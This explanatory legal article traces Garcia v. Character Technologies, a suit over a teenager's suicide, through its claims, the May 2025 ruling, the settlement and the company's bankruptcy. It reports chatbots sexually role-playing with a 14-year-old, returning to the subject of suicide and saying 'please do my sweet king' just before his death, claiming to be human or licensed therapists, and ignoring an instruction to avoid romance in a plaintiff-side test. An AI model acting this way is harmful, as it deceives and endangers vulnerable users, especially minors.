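# Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and her campaign for chatbot safeguards

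## Sewell Setzer's death and the claims in the lawsuit

On October 22, 2024, Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in federal court in Orlando, Florida, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent much of his last ten months talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google and its parent company, Alphabet. A judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots caused the death. Garcia has also campaigned for laws on chatbots.

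### The app

Character.AI is an app for companion chatbots, programs that hold open-ended, human-like conversations and can act as a friend, partner or fictional character over many sessions. Every character on the app runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text by predicting likely words from patterns in its training data. The company opened the service on the web in September 2022 and added a phone app later. The service was free, with an optional $9.99 monthly plan that gave users faster replies and early access to new features.

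ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes how Character.AI users could talk to premade characters or create their own, many of them based on famous people or fiction. To create a character, a user wrote a name, a short description, a greeting and, optionally, some sample dialogue. The LLM wrote everything the character said after the greeting, and its creator could not read other people's conversations with it.

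US law shields websites from most liability for what their users post. In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Garcia (2024) argued that the company's own model, not a user, had produced the words in question. To support this argument, a tester for her side registered as a 13-year-old and created a character instructed never to be romantic or sexual with anyone. The character broke that instruction after a few exchanges.

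Garcia also complained that the design imitated people too well. Dots appeared on the screen as if someone were typing. Characters stammered and wrote "uhm", and many insisted they were real when a user asked. Until about July 2024, the app was rated 12 and over in Apple's store, which Garcia called marketing it as safe for children. The rating then went up to 17.

### April 2023 to February 2024

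Sewell opened his account on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. By May or June, according to Garcia, he was spending more time alone in his room and had left the school's junior varsity basketball team. By August he had lost interest in his classes. He often slept too little, and when his parents took his phone he looked for old devices to use instead. Late in the year he began paying for the subscription with a cash card meant for school snacks.

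Most of his conversations were with characters named after figures in *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. He used invented names. Several characters, including one that posed as a teacher, engaged in sexual role-play with him. The complaint includes screenshots of the role-play and says that he had mentioned his age in the chats.

Setzer used at least two characters presented as sources of emotional support, one of them named "Therapist". The evidence about these characters is thinner. The complaint shows the profile of a self-described licensed therapist, captured six months after his death. It alleges only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something suspected but not yet proved, that the character gave him mental health advice.

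Setzer's parents found him a therapist, whom he saw five times in November and December 2023. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and advised less time on social media, but did not know he was using Character.AI.

On February 23, 2024, after Sewell talked back to a teacher, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about Dany and would do anything to be with her again. Five days later he found the phone and opened the app. The court's May 2025 order quotes the last messages; Garcia (2025) submitted the order and other filings to the US Senate in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*. Sewell promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her, and asked what if he could come home right now. The character replied, "... please do my sweet king". He died that evening.

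### The claims

Garcia is a lawyer, but two outside groups brought the case for her. One was the Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021 to use product liability law against social media companies. The other was the Tech Justice Law Project, whose director, Meetali Jain, said in a press release from the group that "the platform itself is the predator".

Their complaint had eleven counts and relied mainly on strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product without proof that the company was careless. The National Law Review described this as part of the ordinary "tort playbook", in which a plaintiff shows that someone sold a product, that it was defective and unreasonably dangerous, and that it physically hurt a person or damaged property. In this case, the defendants could dispute each of those points.

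Garcia argued that the Character.AI app was a product, citing its identical copies in the app stores, its mass marketing, and an interview in which Shazeer described the company as "product first". The defendants answered that it was a service. Garcia alleged that the app was defectively designed, with training data full of sexual and toxic material, characters made to pass for people, and no working barrier to children. She listed designs that she said would have been safer, including an adults-only rule, parental controls, and a compulsory subscription to keep minors out.

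Two counts, one in strict liability and one in negligence, alleged a failure to warn. Both require that the lack of a warning was a cause of the injury, meaning that a proper warning would have changed what happened. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. The defendants objected that she never claimed to have monitored his use of technology, turned on parental restrictions or made a habit of reading warnings.

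Ordinary negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm. Duty was the hardest to establish, because Florida courts do not generally hold one person liable for another's suicide unless that person had taken on a duty of care, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Garcia's side relied instead on a broader rule that whoever creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions against it. To show that the risk was foreseeable, they cited a paper on LaMDA, a Google chatbot model, in which both founders and their co-authors acknowledged that people extend social expectations to human-like programs even when they know the programs are not human.

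Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the victim belongs to the group the law protects. Garcia argued that the role-play broke Florida's Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act, which forbids simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer the offender knows, or should know, is under 16. The company replied that the messages in the complaint did not amount to simulated sexual activity.

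The claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act required a deceptive or unfair practice that caused actual losses. Garcia cited characters that claimed to be human or to hold professional licenses. In a test in August 2024, a character named "Mental Health Helper" told a tester registered as 13 that it was a real person and not a bot. The losses she claimed were the subscription, the therapy sessions and the medical bills. The defendants said that nothing in the complaint showed the deception had injured Sewell himself. The test does not show this either, because it was run after his death.

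Garcia's unjust enrichment claim alleged that the company had received benefits it would be unfair to keep without paying for them. She named two, Setzer's subscription fees and the intimate conversations the company allegedly used to train its model. She argued that the data was worth more to the company, since by her figures the fees from about 139,000 subscribers fell far short of its running costs of $30 million a month.

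To prove intentional infliction of emotional distress, Garcia had to show deliberate or reckless conduct beyond all bounds of decency that caused severe distress. She alleged that the defendants released the app to children without adequate safeguards and harvested their data, and that she suffered severe distress at losing her first-born son.

The remaining counts (wrongful death, a survival action on behalf of Sewell's estate, and Garcia's loss of his companionship) alleged no new misconduct. They depended on the other counts and on proof that the wrongs alleged in those counts caused Sewell's death.

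Garcia asked for compensation, punitive damages and court orders. The orders would have made the defendants trace and limit their use of minors' data, filter harmful messages to and from users, and warn families that the app was unsuitable for minors. She also sought "algorithmic disgorgement", the deletion of models built with improperly obtained data.

Garcia's lawyers amended the complaint twice. They filed the first amended complaint on November 9, 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, and the court drew the facts in its order from that version. The second, in July 2025, added Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a plaintiff and dropped Alphabet as a defendant.

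### Why Google was a defendant

Garcia also sued Google, which did not run Character.AI. Her case against Google began with the founders' earlier work there on the language model LaMDA. They wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left that November to start Character Technologies, which signed up for Google's cloud computing in May 2023. On August 2, 2024, in a deal reported at $2.7 billion, Google licensed the company's LLM and rehired both founders and several of their colleagues.

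Garcia alleged that these events were all part of one plan. Google let the founders develop something outside the company that was too risky to carry Google's name, she claimed, contributed money, staff and technology, and then took the results back in. In her amended complaint, she also alleged that Google itself had built the first version of the model. Her lawyers argued that Google was therefore liable as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly helping Character Technologies do wrong. Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that being an investor and a supplier did not make it responsible.

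Shazeer contradicted much of her account under oath. In an August 2025 declaration, an exhibit to Garcia's testimony, he said that the company's model drew on research he had published openly while at Google but used no Google trade secrets or proprietary code or data. He also said that Microsoft and Oracle supplied the vast majority of the company's computing power through March 2023, that the Google Cloud contract followed a competitive process with another bidder, and that he did not think of returning to Google until about November 2023. He said he founded the company because he saw an opportunity to advance generative AI, and his lawyers wrote in the accompanying motion that safety concerns and Google's policies "simply had nothing to do with" his departure.

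In their reply, the plaintiffs used his own words against him, quoting a podcast on which he had described the thinking at the new company as "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". The remark shows that he was impatient, and he may well have been impatient with Google's caution, but it doesn't show that he and Google shared a plan.

The two accounts of the company's computing conflict less than they seem to. Shazeer's point about Microsoft and Oracle concerns the period when the company built its early models. Sewell joined in April 2023 and the Google contract dates from May, so nearly all of his use came after Google had become a supplier. A sworn statement and an allegation made largely on information and belief directly contradict each other on whether Google's own code or technology went into the model, and no trial tested either.

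### The dispute over causation

After the lawsuit was filed, Character Technologies posted on X that it was heartbroken by the loss of a user and was adding safety features. In court, Shazeer's lawyers also expressed sympathy but described the harms as "alleged to have been caused" by the service.

The chat logs are fairly strong evidence that the app carried on sexual role-play with a 14-year-old, and that the Daenerys character returned to the subject of suicide after he raised it. According to Garcia, the character asked whether he had a plan, and when he voiced doubts it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. But in another logged exchange, quoted in the order, he tells the same character that he will keep living and asks it not to hurt itself "either", which reads like a promise not to hurt himself.

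The logs are an imperfect record of what the software produced, because users could edit a character's replies and the word "edited" appears under some of the messages in Sewell's account. Garcia could not recover the originals, which she noted might have been more or less harmful. The plaintiffs' later brief also says that Sewell created some of the characters in the sexual and suicidal exchanges, though under Garcia's theory the model still wrote their lines.

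Neither Setzer nor the chatbot mentions death in their last messages, so the meaning has to be inferred. Garcia reads "come home" as her son saying that he would die to join the character and the chatbot urging him on, and the timing makes that reading hard to dismiss. But an LLM continuing a romance might produce the same reply to a character returning from a journey. That would not clear the company, because the defects Garcia alleges include a failure to recognize danger, but it is a different accusation from encouraging suicide. In September 2025, her lawyers cited another message from his final minutes as their most significant evidence, but it is redacted in the public copy of their brief.

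His journal is better evidence of his state of mind than the role-play, because he was not playing anyone in it. In an undated entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without the character, and that when they were apart both of them would "get really depressed and go crazy". He seems to have believed that it had feelings. The app displayed a line in small type, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!", which the defense could cite. Garcia answered that users could hardly see it and that the characters contradicted it.

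The larger claim, that the app caused his depression, rests mostly on the fact that he got worse after he started using it. The complaint mentions no diagnosis from before April 2023, which helps Garcia's case. It also cites his therapist's view that some sort of addiction was causing the decline, but the therapist was talking about social media and had never heard of the app. By the end, he was also having trouble at school and losing sleep, and his phone had been confiscated. Garcia treated these problems as effects of his dependence on the app, but a defense expert could have treated some of them as causes. With discovery still under way, her lawyers told the court that causation was a question for the fact-finder at trial.

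## The May 2025 ruling on free speech and product liability

To get to trial, Garcia had to defeat the defendants' motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case early. A judge deciding such a motion takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. The defendants mainly argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, barred all her claims. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), a 49-page decision by Judge Anne Conway, let all but one of the claims go ahead. She signed it on May 20, and the court entered it the next day.

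### Whether the chatbot's words are speech

The First Amendment restrains courts as well as legislatures, so it can block a private lawsuit that would punish someone for speech. Character Technologies argued on behalf of its users rather than as the speaker. It relied on listeners' rights, the users' First Amendment right to receive speech.

Conway first had to decide whether Character.AI could assert its users' rights. Litigants can normally assert only their own, but courts make exceptions, especially for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Conway reasoned that Garcia's suit likewise sought to restrict what the company could supply, so the company could assert the rights of its users.

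In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman saw a tactical advantage in this approach, since a company that never says who wrote the words can still deny being their publisher if sued for defamation. He also thought the company had given up some of its strongest arguments, and he was uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly addicted to it.

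The company still had to show that there was any speech for users to receive. Conway wrote that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The company had compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in video games, and conversations with them to conversations on social media. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Conway did not dispute that chatbots resemble games, but she found that the company had not explained how they do, or whether they share the features that made games expressive. The law firm Davis+Gilbert interprets her ruling as distinguishing chatbots from game characters, through which people speak to players.

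Conway's other main source was *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expressive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but raised a question about AI in a separate opinion. If people write an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, she wrote, the algorithm carries out their choice. She asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool by asking it to remove hateful content and letting a large language model decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this second case. Her reason seems to have been that no person had chosen what to say, though the order does not put it that way.

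Garcia had proposed such a requirement, that someone must intend to express something. Conway agreed with the company that the test Garcia relied on comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, not words. But she took those cases to show that all speech is expressive, so the company could not win just by pointing out that the output consisted of words.

### What the judge left open

Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and added "at this stage" in the heading of that part of the order. This is much narrower than a ruling that chatbots have no First Amendment protection. The company had asked her to decide that the First Amendment defeated the claims regardless of the evidence. She refused, citing a recent decision by another judge of her court, who had declined to throw out allegations on an unsettled question while the case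 was "in its infancy".

The company could therefore still have raised the defense at summary judgment, a later stage at which a judge looks at the evidence. It could have offered testimony about how its staff trained and tuned the model, or a better explanation of the video-game comparison. If Conway had held that the output was not speech, the company would have had no free-speech defense.

Some accounts left out this distinction. The Courthouse News headline *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) overstated the decision, and Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the lawsuit, said that the outputs "are not protected speech". Garcia was more careful in her Senate testimony that September, saying that the court had "so far rejected" the company's arguments.

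### The product test

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the legal text that Florida's courts follow gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. A mother whose son died in a stabbing, for instance, failed to hold a video-game maker strictly liable for allegedly inspiring the attacker. Apps and social media sites convey words and ideas, but their makers also design how they work, and judges have disagreed about whether to treat them as products.

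Conway drew mainly on two Florida cases. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man struck by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver, and a state trial court ruled that the app was a product because the alleged defect lay in the app and not in any idea it expressed. In the other case, a plaintiff blamed the dating app Grindr for lacking age-detection tools. The Grindr opinion was weak support because it was only a recommendation, and the parties ended the case before a judge adopted it.

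Conway concluded from them that Character.AI is a product when a claim arises from defects in the app, but not when it arises from "ideas or expressions within the app". She had qualified her ruling on speech with "at this stage" but did not use that phrase here.

One way to apply the rule is to ask whether the company could have fixed a problem without changing anything a character says. It could have added an age check or a tool for reporting harmful conversations without altering any dialogue, so the lack of either is a design defect. The sexual dialogue is not a design defect by this test, because Garcia objects to what the characters said.

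The human mannerisms are harder to classify as design or expression. Conway listed them with the design choices, and some clearly belong there, such as the dots that imitate typing, which are part of the interface. But the company could not remove the stammers, the "uhm" or the claims to be a real person without changing what the characters say. It could reply that a character's way of speaking is part of its expression, much as an actor's is. Garcia could answer that the company built the same habits into characters of every kind, whatever ideas they expressed, which makes the habits look more like an engineering decision. The classification also mattered to two other claims, because Conway relied on human-likeness as the defect in the component claim against Google and as the deception under Florida's trade practices law.

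Conway connected the two categories by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is plausible for age checks if they enforced an adults-only rule, since they would have kept a 14-year-old out. It is much less obvious that a reporting button would have prevented anything.

### Duty of care and Google's role

On negligence, Conway found that the defendants owed a duty because the risk was foreseeable. She relied on *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.*, a 1992 case in which the Florida Supreme Court asked whether a defendant had created a "zone of risk" for others; the defendant must also be able to control that risk. She wrote that the complaint was "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew the dangers, and that by releasing the app they had created a risk they could control. She did not accept a narrower argument, that the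 company's control over its app was like a hospital's custody of a patient, because the defendants never had custody of Sewell and Garcia cited no authority for the comparison. Other makers of companion chatbots could owe a duty on the same foreseeable-risk reasoning, though a duty alone would not make them liable.

Conway accepted two theories against Google. Under the first, Google could be liable as the maker of a component. A component maker is liable if its component is defective and causes harm, or if it substantially participates in building the component into a product and thereby makes the product defective. Conway wrote that using technology similar to what Google had already made public would not have been enough. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing power without which the app could not exist.

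The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. For knowledge, Conway pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA. She compared it to a case in which a bank's investigators had noticed unusual activity in the accounts of a man running a Ponzi scheme. The comparison is a bit generous to Garcia, because the investigators had looked at the fraudster's own accounts, whereas Google's researchers had studied LaMDA. The inference therefore depends on how closely Character Technologies' model was related to LaMDA, which Shazeer later disputed under oath.

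Google's best precedent on substantial help was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court found that Twitter had not aided the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use a service open to everyone. Conway distinguished that case, reasoning that Google offered its cloud services only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. Goldman expected both points to look different once Google could present evidence. He also worried that the component theory could make any company that supplies an LLM to another firm strictly liable for whatever that firm builds with it.

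Conway dismissed only one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. She wrote that Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and that in any case the conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother was not present. She also dismissed Alphabet as a defendant, which Garcia had asked to drop, and put off deciding whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders.

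Some of the other claims survived narrowly. Conway let the claim about simulated sexual activity continue because neither side had properly argued whether the messages met the statute's definition. The deceptive practices claim went ahead on the allegation that Sewell thought the characters were real people, though Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters held real licenses. Google had to answer the unjust enrichment claim only because Garcia alleged that it had direct access to Sewell's data. Receiving a model trained on users' data would have been too indirect a benefit to support the claim.

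### Objections and replies

The speech ruling drew most of the criticism. In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Clay Calvert objected to the use of Barrett's opinion. He pointed out that her questions were about whether a platform's owners make editorial choices when software sorts other people's posts. Conway had just decided that the rights at stake belonged to the users. If the rights are theirs, it is hard to see why the absence of a human editor should matter.

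This seems to be the weakest part of Conway's reasoning, and Christian Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, found a useful precedent against it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request delivery of communist propaganda from abroad. The people who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights, even if the foreign governments that sent it did not. Conway had noted in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person, citing a 1983 case in which an appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. Dobson Santiago observed that nothing in that case stops someone who wanted to hear the cat from bringing their own claim.

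The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argued that human choices still shape the output, since developers choose the training material and tune the model, and users steer it with every message. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) quoted Garcia's own complaint, which alleges that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" all the characters. The brief also cited *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, decided a month before Conway's ruling, in which a federal judge in Illinois applied the First Amendment to software whose words and images "its human creators intended". That reasoning fits an LLM less well, because it is not clear, for example, that anyone intended the romantic replies that Garcia's tester got from a character told to avoid romance.

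FIRE also objected that if an LLM's output is never speech, it can never defame anyone, because defamation requires a false statement. People whom chatbots falsely accuse of crimes would then have no defamation claim.

In older cases, courts rejected claims that blamed a death or an act of violence on something a person had watched, played or heard. A mother who blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide lost. So did a Texas state trooper's family, who sued over a Tupac Shakur album that the trooper's killer had listened to. The closest case is *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), in which a federal court in Florida rejected the claim that television had addicted a minor to violence, which he then imitated. Conway cited both *Zamora* and the Shakur case, but only to show that audiences have rights, and did not discuss the plaintiffs' losses.

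Garcia's lawyers had two answers to such arguments. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), they told Conway that the First Amendment protects speech, not predictive text, and that even if the output were speech, it would be too harmful to be protected. Tech Justice Law later expanded on the first answer, describing the output as words that a program strings together by probability, without the human intention that expression requires.

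The second answer looks stronger. People write and approve songs and broadcasts, which then reach everyone in the same form. A companion chatbot composes each reply for one user, who may be a child in distress, and nobody at the company reads it first. These differences are a good reason to expect more care from the company, but they do little to show that the replies are not speech, since a private conversation between two people plainly is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also warned that if the replies are not considered speech, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration.

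Dobson Santiago accepted that users have a right to receive chatbot output but thought claims like Garcia's could still proceed, because "coverage is not immunity". A court would not be punishing an idea by upholding a claim about missing age checks. But he conceded that a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its speech. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but when a system holds a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, the defect is in what it says.

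Goldman went further and called the distinction between design and expression "completely nonsensical", arguing that designing an app is expressive and that nobody can describe its defects without describing what it does. He added that an app without age checks could not be defective, because the First Amendment forbade the government to require them. The Supreme Court undercut the argument about age checks in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. Goldman's argument that design is expressive is harder to answer for the chatbots' mannerisms than for the reporting tool.

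### The request for an appeal and later cases

Defendants in federal court usually cannot appeal the denial of a motion to dismiss until the case is over. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, a judge can make an exception for a controlling and debatable question of law whose resolution might significantly speed up the case. Character Technologies asked Conway to make one. FIRE supported the request, warning that early rulings on a new technology can set the law for decades. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) also supported it. Conway declined to consider these and two other outside briefs, which she found unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

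On July 15, 2025, Conway refused permission for an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two reasons for her decision: the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that court would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations. FIRE had presented the issue as a pure question of law that might end the whole lawsuit. Conway's first reason suggests she thought at least some of the claims could survive a finding that the output was speech. The case settled before she returned to the question or a higher court reviewed her ruling.

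The order does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court, and courts hearing defamation cases have treated chatbot output differently. Two days before the order, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a suit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. She applied ordinary defamation law and did not address whether the output was speech. In July 2026, Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, had let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit against Google over false accusations that its Bard chatbot allegedly produced. Neither decision contradicts Conway's, because she left open whether chatbot output is speech, but both are difficult to reconcile with the view that she decided it is not.

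Her product ruling has been received more favorably. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as extending the reasoning courts had used in social media addiction lawsuits to generative AI. The next big test may come in California, where a state court is handling about a dozen suits against OpenAI together. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in that litigation as a "software based service", and in May 2026 the National Law Review still listed the choice between product and service as an unsettled question.

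The free-speech defense is also back before a federal court in Florida, in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

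## Discovery, settlement and the company's bankruptcy

The May 2025 ruling allowed the case to move to discovery, when each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. Garcia's lawyers filed their second amended complaint on July 1, 2025. It brought ten claims, seven of them against Shazeer, and left out the claims that Conway had dismissed or the parties had agreed to drop. According to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025), the new version gave more detail about the app's technical design and Google's alleged help.

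### Whether a Florida court could try the founders

Conway had given the plaintiffs 90 days to gather evidence on whether her court had power over the two founders. By August 19, Shazeer had handed over about 430 documents, and the plaintiffs had asked to question him under oath. Both founders then renewed their motions to be dismissed from the case, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025).

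Shazeer had sworn that he had never lived or done business in Florida, and the plaintiffs did not dispute this. They argued instead that the company was his "alter ego". Under this theory, a court can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner if the plaintiff shows that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that the owner used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury.

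Shazeer's lawyers disputed every part of this in the motion that Garcia later attached to her Senate testimony. They wrote that the company had a working board, outside accountants and its own payroll, and had raised nearly $200 million in two funding rounds. They argued that even if the founders had left Google to escape its safety rules, which Shazeer denied, that would not be a misuse of a corporation, as hiding assets or defrauding creditors would be. They also argued that the theory fails regardless of the evidence, because it works only if the company itself is a resident of Florida, and Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation based in California.

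Garcia replied in September that the founders knew the dangers, dominated the company's management and took part in the misconduct themselves, according to Mealey's *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says* (2025). Control was probably easier to argue, since the two men had founded and run the company. Improper purpose looks much harder, because a company can be reckless without being a sham. If the founders had won, they would not have been cleared of the allegations, and Garcia could have tried to sue them in another state.

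She was still arguing the point in December 2025, according to Law360's timeline, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. It shows no ruling on the renewed motions before the parties settled a month later.

### The dispute over Sewell's last messages

Garcia told the Senate in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see the messages from Sewell's last minutes that her lawyers had cited in court. She said the company had claimed them as confidential "trade secrets". She asked Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data.

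Courts often let a company mark material as confidential during discovery, and sometimes only the other side's lawyers may read it, not their clients. That would explain how Garcia's lawyers could rely on a message she had never read. It is unclear why the messages would be trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors do not have them. A chatbot's replies may reveal something about the model, but anyone could get replies by using the app, and Garcia had already published many of Sewell's chats in her complaint. However, this is her description of the company's position, and the company may have claimed confidentiality for a whole batch of records rather than for these messages specifically.

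### How the case ended

On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had "agreed to a mediated settlement in principle" (quoted in Dawn). The agreement covered Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants also agreed to settle four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT.

The court then conditionally dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause for reopening the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

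A dispute over legal fees followed in February. An Orlando law firm asked for a share of the settlement and complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and the judge ordered the firm to produce documents to support them, according to Law360.

The settlement took nine months to complete, partly because it needed approval from other courts. Judges commonly review settlements involving children, who cannot sign away their own legal claims. Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a review of court records published by the app maker Veisund, traces the steps through a notice in which the New York plaintiff described a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants". A California probate court approved the global settlement in July 2026, and a referee approved the individual settlements on October 11.

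On October 15, Garcia and Sewell's father filed a notice of dismissal with prejudice, which bars them from bringing the same claims again. They wrote that they had received all required court approvals. By Moen's count, three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month.

The settlement terms are not on the docket, so the public does not know how much the families received, who paid, or whether the defendants promised to change anything. No jury heard the evidence, and no court found any defendant liable or recorded an admission of liability. By settling, Garcia avoided a trial over causation and a possible appeal on free speech, and the defendants avoided a public examination of their internal documents. Calvert, who had criticized Conway's speech ruling, predicted in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) that litigation would continue for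 a long time.

### Changes to the app

Character Technologies changed the app several times while the case was pending. In October 2024, as the lawsuit became public, the company announced a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention hotline when they typed certain phrases about self-harm. The timing closely links the pop-up to the suit, although the company had probably started work on it before Garcia filed.

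In December 2024, the company announced a separate model for teenagers, meant to steer their conversations away from sexual and other sensitive material. Two Texas parents had sued it on December 9, so their case is at least as likely as Garcia's to have prompted the announcement. The company also introduced parental controls, which Garcia's complaint had listed among safer designs.

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced its largest change, a ban on open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia had testified to the Senate six weeks earlier, and the day before that hearing a Colorado family had sued over the death of their 13-year-old daughter. The timing doesn't show how much effect Garcia's lawsuit had, but the new rule was close to the adults-only rule she had asked for.

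In an NBC News interview reposted by Latest News Todays, Garcia said the decision came "about three years too late". Three years earlier, the company had just opened the service to the public. She said it should not have released chatbots to children without proper safeguards.

If the case had gone to trial, Garcia could not have used these changes to prove that the earlier app was defective. Federal evidence rules exclude evidence of later safety improvements for that purpose, to avoid penalizing companies for making them. She could have used the changes to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company had disputed that.

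### Bankruptcy and the sale of the app

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, a day after the referee approved the settlements. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. It also pauses most lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims generally have to wait alongside its other creditors.

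The chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

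Garcia's lawsuit alone cannot explain the bankruptcy. The company also faced other families' suits and government investigations, and its finances had been weak before anyone sued. Garcia noted in her complaint that subscriptions fell far short of covering the company's costs, and both founders had returned to Google before she sued.

Disney made the opening bid, known as a stalking horse bid, which sets the minimum for other bidders to beat. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) dates the agreement to October 13. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims it held. According to Faisal, the license covers code for training and safety but no user data or finished models.

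The sale of the app itself was more contentious because it included users' conversations. On October 15, a coalition of 40 attorneys general called for protections for children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). A month later, the company named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge made it identify the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

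By then, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale. They said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them minors'. The $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a higher bid. Character.AI valued the bid at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won its license for the original $20 million. Neither sale is final, because the court postponed the hearing on them from December 3 and 4 to December 7 and 8.

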